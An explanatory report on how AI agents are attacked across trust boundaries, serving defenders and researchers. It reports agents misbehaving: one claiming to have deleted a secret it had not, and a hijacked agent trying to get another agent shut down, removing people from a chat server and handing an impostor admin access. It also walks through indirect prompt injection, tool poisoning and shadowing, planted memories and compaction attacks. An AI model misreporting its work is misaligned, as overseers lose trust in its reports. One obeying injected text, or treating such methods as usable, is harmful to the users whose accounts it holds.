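# Security threats to AI agents that act across trust boundaries

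## What an agent is and where its trust boundaries lie

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. Agents now write and run software, browse the web and manage email. To do this, they have to read material that strangers wrote, such as web pages and incoming messages, and act through their users' accounts. That combination creates the security problem, because someone who controls a little of what an agent reads may be able to steer what it does with those accounts.

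### The parts of an agent

The term "agent" has no settled definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, applies it to any system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent by its components, as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools. NIST limits its inquiry to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

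The model is the part of an agent that takes in text (and often images) and produces only text. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, a model on its own has no memory from one call to the next and cannot run anything. When people say that a model "uses a tool", they mean that its output contains a structured request that names a function and the values to pass to it. The tool is that function, which might send an email, open a web page or run a piece of code.

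The harness is the software that turns these requests into actions. It calls the model, reads the output, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's next input, and calls the model again, until the task is finished or the harness stops the loop. NIST calls roughly this layer "scaffolding", and Hugging Face distinguishes scaffolding from the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses "harness" broadly, for everything through which a model receives context, proposes actions and uses tools. The broad sense is more convenient for security because it separates the model from all the ordinary software around it. The model's output determines which action the agent attempts, but every attempt passes through code that could block it.

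The context is all the text and images the model receives at one step. It usually includes standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the product), descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and any notes the harness has kept from previous sessions. These have different authors but reach the model together. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions and the task data into a single input.

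An agent's authority is what it is able and permitted to do, including the accounts and credentials it uses. The user delegates most of this authority. A mail server will send a message if the login is valid, and it cannot detect what text led the agent to make the request.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties trusted to different degrees. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, put the boundary between an untrusted source, such as an email or a web page, and a dangerous "sink". A sink is anything that can change or disclose something, such as a command line, a network connection, or a cloud account. An attack needs a path from the source to the sink, and in an agent that path runs through the context. Untrusted content is anything in the context that someone other than the user or the operator could have written.

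### An email assistant, step by step

For example, an assistant might have tools to read a user's inbox, search the user's files and send messages. The user asks it to go through the new mail and to find and send any document a client requests.

1. The harness assembles the first context from the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. No stranger has written any of it, and the agent has not yet used any authority.
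2. The model's output requests the new mail, and the harness fetches it with the user's login. The authority is the user's, and so is the wording that prompted the request.
3. The messages enter the context. From now on, anyone who knows the user's address could have written part of what the model receives. Email formatting can also hide text from the screen while leaving it in the message, so the user and the model may not be reading the same thing.
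4. The model's output requests a file search, which the harness runs with the user's access rights. The search terms now depend partly on strangers' mail. The results add still more text, some of it from colleagues or from outsiders who once shared a document.
5. The model's output requests that a message go out with a file attached. It leaves from the user's account, under the user's name. The recipient, the attachment and the wording all depend on the whole context, and nobody can call the file back.
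6. The model writes a summary for the user. It draws on the same mixed context, and it may be all that the user ever looks at.

The agent acts with the user's authority from step 2 onwards. Only the list of possible authors changes. This happens at step 3, during a routine operation, and doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

The obvious attack on such an assistant is an email with hidden instructions to collect private messages and pass them to the attacker. Both the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describe this attack. It is an indirect prompt injection, and if the agent takes the action the attacker chose, the attacker has hijacked it. Such attacks can also do harm without stealing data. In one test scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for urgent emails,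 and text inside a fake marketing message is meant to make the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack worked, the user would see a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. This is evidence that attackers are trying the technique, but it does not by itself establish how often it works.

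### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file named STAT in a system directory, SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

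The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it as the destination for the debugging notes. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, found that it was, and let the notes overwrite the billing records.

Every access check worked as designed. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from Tymshare, for writing the statistics, and another from whoever ran it, for writing the debugging notes, but it had no way to specify which authority to use. The term "confused deputy" comes from this case and describes a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its own authority.

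Hardy finds a flaw in each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but no directory had that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare did let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two, and permissions unrelated to files had the same defect. Meanwhile, the rule for whether a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

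A narrower licence would not have been enough either. If Tymshare had allowed the compiler to write only to STAT, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. Hardy makes this point in passing, and it matters for agents. Least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access its current task needs, limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still be tricked into misusing the access it has.

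Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would give it one for the debugging file. A user who had no capability for BILL could not provide one. Each request would then carry its own permission, so the compiler could no longer apply one party's permission to another party's request.

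The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler, and in some ways a worse one. The Tymshare user could choose only the name of an output file, and the compiler's code fixed everything else. A stranger writing to the assistant's user can propose the entire action, including the tool, the file and the recipient. The compiler's programmers could also tell from the code on whose behalf each write operation was made, so they knew which capability it should use. The assistant's request to send a message looks the same whether the user's words or a stranger's led to it, unless the harness tracks where the text came from.

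### Attacks on agents, jailbreaks and misuse

People often discuss hijacking together with jailbreaks and the misuse of agents, which involve different attackers and victims. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and coaxes a model past its developer's rules, for example to get instructions it would normally refuse to give. In misuse, a criminal directs an agent against someone else, as when an intruder has it search a company's network for weaknesses, and the agent does what the person in charge of it wants. In a hijacking, the attacker is a third party who may never have had direct access to the agent, and the agent's user is honest and usually the victim. This report covers only attacks on the agent. NIST and the Frontier Model Forum also separate the use of agents for cyberattacks from agent security.

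A model should refuse a malicious user's request, but if an email is malicious, it should disregard the email and carry on with the user's request. Anthropic tests for both behaviours. When users asked for malicious help with code, Claude Opus 5 refused 89% of the time and Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, refused 90%. In browser tests with extra safeguards off, injected text hijacked Opus 5 in 3.7% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 29.7%. Because the hijacking rates differed by a factor of eight despite similar refusal rates, a buyer can infer little about one from a good record on the other.

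Agents also cause harm without an attacker, when they misread a request or take a reckless shortcut. Some of the same controls help, but these accidents do not depend on a trust boundary.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most evidence about hijacking takes the form of an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Researchers calculate this rate per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. For the per-scenario rate, researchers set up test scenarios, each with its own user task and attacker goal, and let the attacker try many times in each. The rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

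| Model and test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public competition | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5, coding, with a filter on tool results | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

The competition figures come from Dziemian and colleagues and the coding figures from Anthropic, whose automated attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 by the share of attempts that succeeded, but less than three times as vulnerable by the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The same data therefore give Opus 4.5 an attack success rate of 0.5% by attempts and 35% by scenarios.

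The success rate per attempt is not enough to calculate the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5 in the coding test, with *p* = 0.0056 and *k* = 200, that is about 67%, or 27 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker actually succeeded in 13, because the roughly 45 successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios that were much easier than the rest. The two rates can even move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a filter to Mythos 5, the rate per attempt fell slightly while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, though with so few successes this may well be chance.

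A success rate per scenario also can't be interpreted without the number of tries. CAISI ran five malicious tasks against an agent built on a model from October 2024. Its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one try at each task, and 80% when it repeated each attack 25 times. A rate per attempt depends just as heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition made 271,588 tries and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all tries, and Dziemian and colleagues report the second kind of figure.

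The definition of success also varies. CAISI counted a hijacking if the agent completed the attacker's task, whereas most of the competition's scenarios also required that the agent's final reply give no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed, because the competition's attackers could see the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A low rate does not guarantee safety. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker who sends a thousand emails to equally vulnerable assistants should expect about five to work.

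### Where the weakness lies

Views differ on whether, and how, to stop a stranger's text from turning an agent's authority against its user. Some argue that nothing will fully prevent it, because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. Others think training can teach models to disregard instructions from the wrong source so consistently that hijacking becomes rare. Many system designers accept that a model will sometimes be deceived and rely on ordinary software around it to block any harmful actions that result. Still others argue that the harm depends on what an agent can reach and whose text it reads, and that the surest remedy is to limit both.

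## The classes of threat, by the boundary they cross

People who disagree about where the weakness lies often have different attacks in mind. A filter that catches hidden instructions on a web page won't stop a plug-in whose code steals passwords. For deciding where to put controls, sorting attacks by the trust boundary they cross is more useful than sorting them by technique, because a designer could install a check at each boundary. Many surveys sort by technique, and Chu (2026) objects in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that such a list doesn't show where to put a control.

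Most of these boundaries are easy to locate in the description of an agent that Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, use. At each step the harness assembles the context as

*c* = φ(*τ*, *m*, *s*)

where *τ* is the history of the task (the user's request, the agent's actions and the results that came back), *m* is the memory kept from earlier sessions, and *s* is the set of installed skills and tool descriptions. An attacker who can change neither the model nor the harness has to work through one of the three inputs. A web page or an email enters through *τ*, a planted memory through *m* and a poisoned tool description through *s*. Messages from other agents and from impostors also enter through *τ*, but there the agent's response depends on who it takes the sender to be. Malicious code inside a tool and stolen credentials don't fit the formula, since neither has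 to pass through the context at all.

### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" is older than today's agents. In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the problem to OpenAI as "command injection". The same month, a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had an equivalent of SQL injection, and called it a prompt-injection attack. The software developer Simon Willison used the term independently that September and popularized it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name or an address, and the website passes it to the database, which runs it. The comparison fitted because early applications also pasted a user's text into the same string as the developer's instructions.

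In those cases the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the attacker no longer had to be the user. An attacker can put instructions in web pages or email, and the model reads them when an innocent user's request causes the application to fetch that content. The researchers called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools and their own test applications. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked.

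The attacker controls a piece of content and may have no other contact with the agent. An agent encounters a malicious web page, social media post or code repository only when someone's request leads it there, although an attacker can try to raise a page's search ranking. An attacker can also email the target directly. Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat, running in a sidebar of Microsoft's browser, responded to text on the open page that the user could not see. Images can carry instructions too, which matters for agents that operate a computer from screenshots because everything on the screen, including advertisements, enters the context.

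*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security research, describes a hypothetical phone assistant with permission to read the screen and open apps. Its user visits a page with an advertisement containing text too small for a person to notice, and the text requests a bank transfer. The phone's operating system confirms that the assistant may capture the screen and open the banking app. If the user has authorised payments in advance, the transfer goes through. As at Tymshare, the system checked the program's permissions without checking whose request it was carrying out.

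For an injection to cause harm, the injected text has to enter the model's context, the model has to output a tool call that follows it, the harness has to run that call, and the tool has to reach something worth stealing or changing. The text crosses the trust boundary at the first step. Much of the disagreement over defences is about which step to block.

The attacker misuses the user's authority, but some attacks need very little of it. Greshake and colleagues list six kinds of harm: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, the spread of malware, manipulated content and denial of service. Intrusion requires a model with powerful tools, but an attacker can make a model misreport a document's contents even if its only tool is the one that fetched the document.

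An ordinary prompt injection lasts only as long as its text stays in the agent's context. After that, the attacker has to get the text in front of the agent again, though any messages the agent has already sent can't be unsent.

### Concealment

A user who notices a hijacking can change a password or call the bank, so an attacker benefits if the user doesn't notice. Dziemian and colleagues use "concealment" for an attack that succeeds while the agent's final reply gives no clue that anything went wrong. Concealing an attack's effect in this way is independent of hiding its instructions from the user, for example by writing them in white text on a white page.

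An agent can conceal a harmful action because the same model, working from the same context, both takes the action and reports it. If a stranger's text can determine which tool the agent calls, it can also influence how the agent describes the call. The harness can keep a better record because ordinary software can log every tool call and the values passed to it, and text in the context can't change how that software records them. But few users read these logs, and an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour produces more entries than anyone could check.

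An agent can misreport its own work even when no one is attacking it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of six agents run in a live laboratory for two weeks claimed to have deleted a secret, when it had only reset its email account and the data was still recoverable. Reassuring replies are therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, and inaccurate ones don't strongly suggest an attack.

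### Tools, skills and MCP servers

Many agents get tools from outside companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, for example to search a company's files or send email, and the harness connects to it as a client. Shi and colleagues divide the exchange into three stages:

1. The server sends a description of each tool in ordinary language, and the harness adds it to the context so that the model can choose among the tools.
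2. When the model's output requests a tool, the harness sends the request to the server, which runs its own code.
3. The server returns a result, and the harness adds that to the context as well.

The boundary here is between the user and the supplier of the tool. The supplier, who owns the server, writes part of the agent's context at two points and, between them, runs code on whatever data the agent has sent. A measurement study cited by Shi and colleagues counted more than 34,000 third-party tool endpoints in a single MCP store.

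*MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), from the agent security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions placed in a tool's description. The company connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers but whose description also contained instructions that an ordinary user would not see. When the agent used the tool, it first read the user's private login keys and a configuration file that typically holds credentials for other servers, then sent both to the malicious server along with the numbers. Cursor did ask the user to approve the call, but its dialog left out the part of the input that contained the keys, so the user could approve the theft without knowing about it.

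In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected the agent to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. The malicious tool's description gave false information about how to use the email tool. The agent then sent all emails to the attacker's address, even when the user had specified someone else, and did not mention the change outside the tool call. The company calls this attack shadowing, and it works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool.

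Shadowing shows a limit of granting permissions tool by tool. The number-adding tool neither needed nor had access to email, but its description entered the same context as the email tool's, and the model's output combined the two. Willison connects such attacks to the confused deputy, writing that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". In Hardy's terms, the malicious server had no capability to send email, so it got the agent to use the user's capability.

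An approval can also go out of date. Invariant Labs describes a "rug pull", in which a server offers a harmless tool description, waits for the user to approve it, and later replaces it. Public package repositories have had the same problem for years. A client can guard against it by storing a fingerprint of the approved description and rejecting any version that doesn't match. This check is deterministic, but it doesn't catch a description that was malicious from the start.

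Both experiments used one client, and the company gave no success rates. It said that other clients would be vulnerable if they did not check or display descriptions properly. That is plausible given how MCP works, but the company sells protection against such attacks.

Some attacks in this class contain no instruction to disobey the user. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP threats, describes attacks that bias the choice between tools: servers with names almost identical to those of trusted ones, and descriptions that praise a tool so highly that the model selects it over safer alternatives. An agent could do what its user asked and still send the user's data to the wrong company.

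Malicious code in a tool can do harm even when the model makes no mistake. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool is a threat both as code and as a source of injected text. For example, a user might ask an agent to send an email, and the agent might choose a suitable tool that works as described but also copies each message to its maker. The theft happens in software that the model could not inspect, so making the model more resistant to injection would not help.

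Skills combine both problems. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that the harness loads when a task calls for it. Ruan and colleagues point out that a poisoned skill can keep performing its advertised function while carrying hidden instructions, malicious logic or a trigger that activates it later. Unlike a web page, a skill is supposed to contain instructions, so a model that has learned to disregard commands in data would still have good reason to follow them in a skill. The decision to trust a skill therefore has to be made when someone installs it. A malicious skill or server then affects every session until someone removes it.

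### Planted memories

Many harnesses store notes and put some of them back into the context in later sessions. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injection could outlast a session by getting itself copied into such a store. The agent then crosses a boundary in time, because on Friday it may treat text that came from a stranger on Monday as its own knowledge.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide long-term memory into facts, such as a user's preferences, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures the agent can load and follow. They regard procedures as the most valuable target because a stored procedure directs what the agent does, whereas a stored fact only informs it. They also identify four ways in which text gets into memory:

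- An explicit instruction tells the agent to remember something.
- The operator's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important.
- The harness has the model condense a long conversation when the context fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure.

In the first case somebody's text dictates what to save, but in the other three the model decides, so an attacker can supply a false statement that looks worth keeping and contains no command for a filter to find. Dash and colleagues tested existing prompt injection defences against memory attacks and found that coverage was incomplete, with the biggest gaps where the planted text resembled ordinary information.

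To succeed, the attacker has to cause a write, control what it says, and have the agent retrieve the entry in a later session. This is harder than an ordinary injection, which only has to work once, in the current session. But in the attack Dash and colleagues describe, one successful write is enough, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything after that. They found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from. When the email assistant first reads a message, the harness can label it as outside mail. If the assistant then saves a claim from that message as a note, the label is lost, and the next session receives the claim as part of the assistant's own notes.

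Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attack in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory can go unused for several conversations until the assistant retrieves it to answer a relevant question. They measured writing, retrieval and influence on later conversations separately. The false memory was written up to 99.8% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the whole attack may succeed less often because the memory must also be retrieved and influence a later conversation.

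Earlier research often gave the attacker direct access to the memory store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls that assumption impractical, because the attacker would need the user's credentials. An attacker who does have access can add an entry without tricking the model into saving it, but the entry still has to mislead the model when the agent retrieves it.

A planted procedure can also become more entrenched with use. Some agents revise their stored procedures after each run, and Dash and colleagues argue that this process treats any step that ran without an error as validated. Later revisions build on the attacker's step. A user who reviews the procedure after a month would find the step in the middle of a routine that has worked every time.

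Research on these slower attacks started late. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that extend across sessions. Dash and colleagues published such a benchmark in June 2026.

### Summaries that replace the user's words

An agent on a long task can lose track of who wrote what within one session. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can take in, the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called "compaction". In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In every one, the harness inserted the summary as a message from the user.

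This can defeat a defence that would otherwise work. Progent reads the user's request before any tool runs, derives a list of permitted actions, and has ordinary software block everything else. In one example from Fei and colleagues, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The agent reads a transaction record that contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment, because answering a question about spending does not require one. Then the session compacts, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent reads the summary in place of the user's words and derives permission for exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

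The error was that the harness presented a stranger's words, which a model had quoted, as the user's own. The summary was accurate, the permissions were as narrow as they could be, and Progent enforced them correctly.

Compaction can also alter a permission that the user stated clearly. In another test, the user named the account for the rent, and a notice from the attacker mentioned a different account as plain information. Policies derived from a leading model's summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another, while policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it. Removing account numbers from the summary did not solve the problem, because a policy that does not specify a recipient may allow a transfer to anyone.

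Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any authorisation system that sees only text, without a record of who wrote it. Let *p* be the probability that the system allows a payment to the account in a genuine record, and *q* the probability that it allows the payment when an attacker has written the record. Then

*p* − *q* ≤ *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It runs from 0, when no test could tell them apart, to 1, when a test could always do so. If an attacker copies the format of a genuine invoice well enough to make *d* zero, the system has to accept the forged invoice exactly as often as the real one. The leading models' summaries fit this pattern. They usually flagged planted instructions, which look unlike anything in a normal invoice, but rarely flagged a planted account number.

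The theorem does not apply if the harness passes the user's words to the authorisation system unchanged, and Fei and colleagues build a defence on that basis. The theorem applies again when the user leaves the choice of account to a document, unless the system can authenticate where the document came from. Their experiments also depend on a change they made to Progent, which normally derives its policy once per session. Deriving a new policy for each request made Progent practical for long sessions, raising the agent's completion rate on later tasks from 12% to 68%, but it also introduced the vulnerability.

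### Other agents

Agents increasingly send messages and tasks to one another, either within one company's system or through public protocols such as A2A (Agent-to-Agent). An attacker may run one of these agents or may have hijacked it. In either case, the attack crosses the boundary between two agents, and the attacker could misuse the receiving agent's authority, which may be much greater than the sender's.

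Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023 that injected text could behave like a computer worm. An assistant that reads and sends email would pick up the text and could pass it on to other assistants. An application that shares its memory with others could also spread it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a malicious input can move between agents and reappear in later decisions.

Shapira and colleagues observed a small part of such a process. They gave each agent its own virtual machine, an email account and a persistent memory, and placed no restrictions on its tools. Twenty researchers then tried to make the agents fail. One of them persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the group's chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents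 had to behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members. Ash emailed another agent to try to get it to shut down, and removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

Ash also sent the link to another agent and explained what it was for, although it had no instruction to do so from the researcher or the document. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this extended the attacker's reach to a second agent. One shared link is far from a worm, which would have to make each new host both obey the text and pass it on. But the case shows that an attack may spread without an instruction to spread it, because agents share information as part of their normal work.

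The laboratory was also more permissive than a careful company would be. Agents could edit their own operating instructions, and some had full administrative control of their machines. The experiment is good evidence of what can happen under those conditions, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

Communication between agents can help the defender as well. In the same study, an agent named Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, complied with the same request. After the two read each other's activity summaries, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. But agreement between agents adds little assurance if they rely on the same evidence. When a researcher emailed both agents to say that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account, both checked by messaging that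 account. They happened to be right to reject the email, but if someone had stolen the account, the thief could have given them the same answer.

Delegation creates a less obvious problem, because one agent can mislead another without passing on any malicious text. Suppose the email assistant reads a forged invoice and asks a finance agent to pay it. The finance agent receives a correctly formatted request from a colleague's assistant, which has a valid login, but it doesn't see the email that prompted the request. Even if its model is good at separating a user's instructions from a stranger's, it lacks the information to do so here. Shapira and colleagues add that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's and the result affects a third party.

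The effect ends with the receiving agent's session unless that agent stores something. Before the session ends, however, the text may have reached other agents whose owners have never heard of the attacker.

### Identity and borrowed credentials

Identity threats arise when an online service cannot tell whether a request reflects what an agent's user wants, or when an agent cannot tell whether a request comes from its user.

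Services usually recognise an agent by a credential that belongs to the user or that the user has lent to it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes today's credentials as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". A bearer secret works for whoever holds it. An exportable one can leave the machine where the agent runs, and a broadly scoped one gives access to more than the current task requires. Invariant Labs extracted login keys of this kind from Cursor. After a theft, the attacker no longer needs the agent, and the credential keeps working after the session ends, until it expires or somebody revokes it.

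A service can't easily rely on unusual behaviour as a warning sign. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an agent may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so its behaviour doesn't identify it the way a person's habits might. Services that do rely on behaviour may penalise the wrong people. Shi and colleagues recount that in December 2025, payment and messaging apps reportedly froze the accounts of people whose phone assistant had tapped the screen faster than a human could. *AI Identity* describes credentials that name both an agent and its owner, which would at least let a service trace an action to someone accountable.

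Verifying which agent made a request does not establish why the agent made it. Shi and colleagues call this the mismatch between trust and authorisation. A conventional system checks an identity once, grants a fixed set of permissions and relies on the program to behave as designed, but an agent's behaviour depends on what it has read since the check. An agent allowed to read email so that it can summarise meeting notes can use the same permission to search for password-reset links after a prompt injection. Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will always stay within its permissions. The proof rules out perfect prediction across all agents and inputs, but a mail server can still refuse a particular message when an agent tries to send it.

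In the other direction, the attacker controls how they appear to the agent. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed their chat display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the two had already talked, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had none of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and record of past interactions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

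Putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would have helped on that chat service, as Shapira and colleagues say, but an agent that also takes messages through email and other channels needs an equivalent for each. Stricter checks can also lock out honest users. When Doug and Mira rejected the claim that their owner's account had been compromised, they also rejected every other way to prove identity, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained access.

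Verified identity can make matters worse if an agent treats it as a reason to stop checking. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested how agents respond to the identity that other agents display. Hiding the identity improved results in 20 of 24 combinations of harness and vulnerability measure. Verifying it increased the final harm in every harness, which the paper attributes to the added credibility of a cue that the agents already relied on too much. These interventions were tested only on MiniMax-M3, so the size of the effect may differ for other models. A hijacked agent can still prove its identity, because authentication only establishes who sent a request. Deciding whether the sender may have what it asks for is a separate step, authorisation.

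### Which attacks need a deceived model

In the table, an attack deceives the model if it works by putting false or unauthorised text in the context and getting the model to follow it. Other attacks succeed even against a model with perfect judgement, so only controls outside the model can stop them. Several classes include both kinds.

| Class | What the attacker controls | Boundary crossed | Authority misused | Does it outlast the session? | Must the model be deceived? |
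|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Web pages, emails, documents, code repositories or images | From an outside author into the context | The user's accounts and the agent's tools | Not by itself, though its consequences may | Yes |
| Tools and add-ons | Tool descriptions, skills or server code | From a supplier into the context or the running software | The tool's own access, and that of other connected tools | Yes, until someone removes the add-on | Yes for poisoned descriptions and instructions; no for malicious code |
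| Memory and summaries | Text that the agent stores or condenses | From an earlier session or turn into a later one | Whatever the agent may do when the text returns | Yes for stored memory; a summary normally affects the current session | Yes when the agent acts on the text; no for the planting, if the attacker can write to the store directly |
| Other agents | Messages or delegated tasks | From one agent to another | The receiving agent's accounts and tools | Only if an agent stores the text | Yes, somewhere along the chain, unless the attacker runs the sending agent and the receiver obeys it by design |
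| Identity | A stolen credential or a false identity | Between the agent and a service, or between the agent and the person giving it orders | Everything the credential or the apparent owner may do | Yes, until someone revokes the access | No for a stolen credential; yes for impersonation that relies on the model's judgement |

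## The view that the weakness is inherent in language models

Most of the attacks described so far work by getting a model to follow text it should have ignored. Some security specialists think nobody will fully prevent this as long as agents run on today's kind of language model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a prominent case for this view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C argues that language models don't allow the kind of fix that engineers used against SQL injection. Many web developers assume that the two problems are alike and will have similar remedies, which David C considers dangerous.

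### How databases stopped SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A shop's website might look up a customer's orders by pasting whatever the visitor types into a command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name starts and ends. If the customer is called O'Brien, the command becomes

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'O'Brien'`

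and the database takes the name to be "O" and treats the rest as part of the command. Here the result is only an error. But an attacker who types a quotation mark followed by valid SQL may be able to read or change the whole database.

With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the name separately. The command goes first, with a gap where the name belongs:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

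The database determines which operation to perform before it receives the name. It can then only compare the name with the entries in the customer column, so nothing a visitor types as the name can run as a command, and the developer doesn't have to recognise malicious input.

According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, this time with no equivalent of the parameterised query.

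### Why a language model has no equivalent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ in its context, it calculates a probability for every possible next token:

P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

The software running the model uses the probabilities the model calculates to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email are all part of that one sequence. A developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are usually tokens too, so they change the probabilities without making any output impossible. As David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'"; the model has no stage that fixes the operation before the email arrives.

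David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The model can only do its job if the content of a CV affects the score, and the hidden instruction affects the output through the same calculation as a truthful line about work experience.

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares this weakness to one in early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so callers could imitate the signals. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. He argues that nobody can separate data from control in a language model this way, because much of the model's power comes from letting data change what it does.

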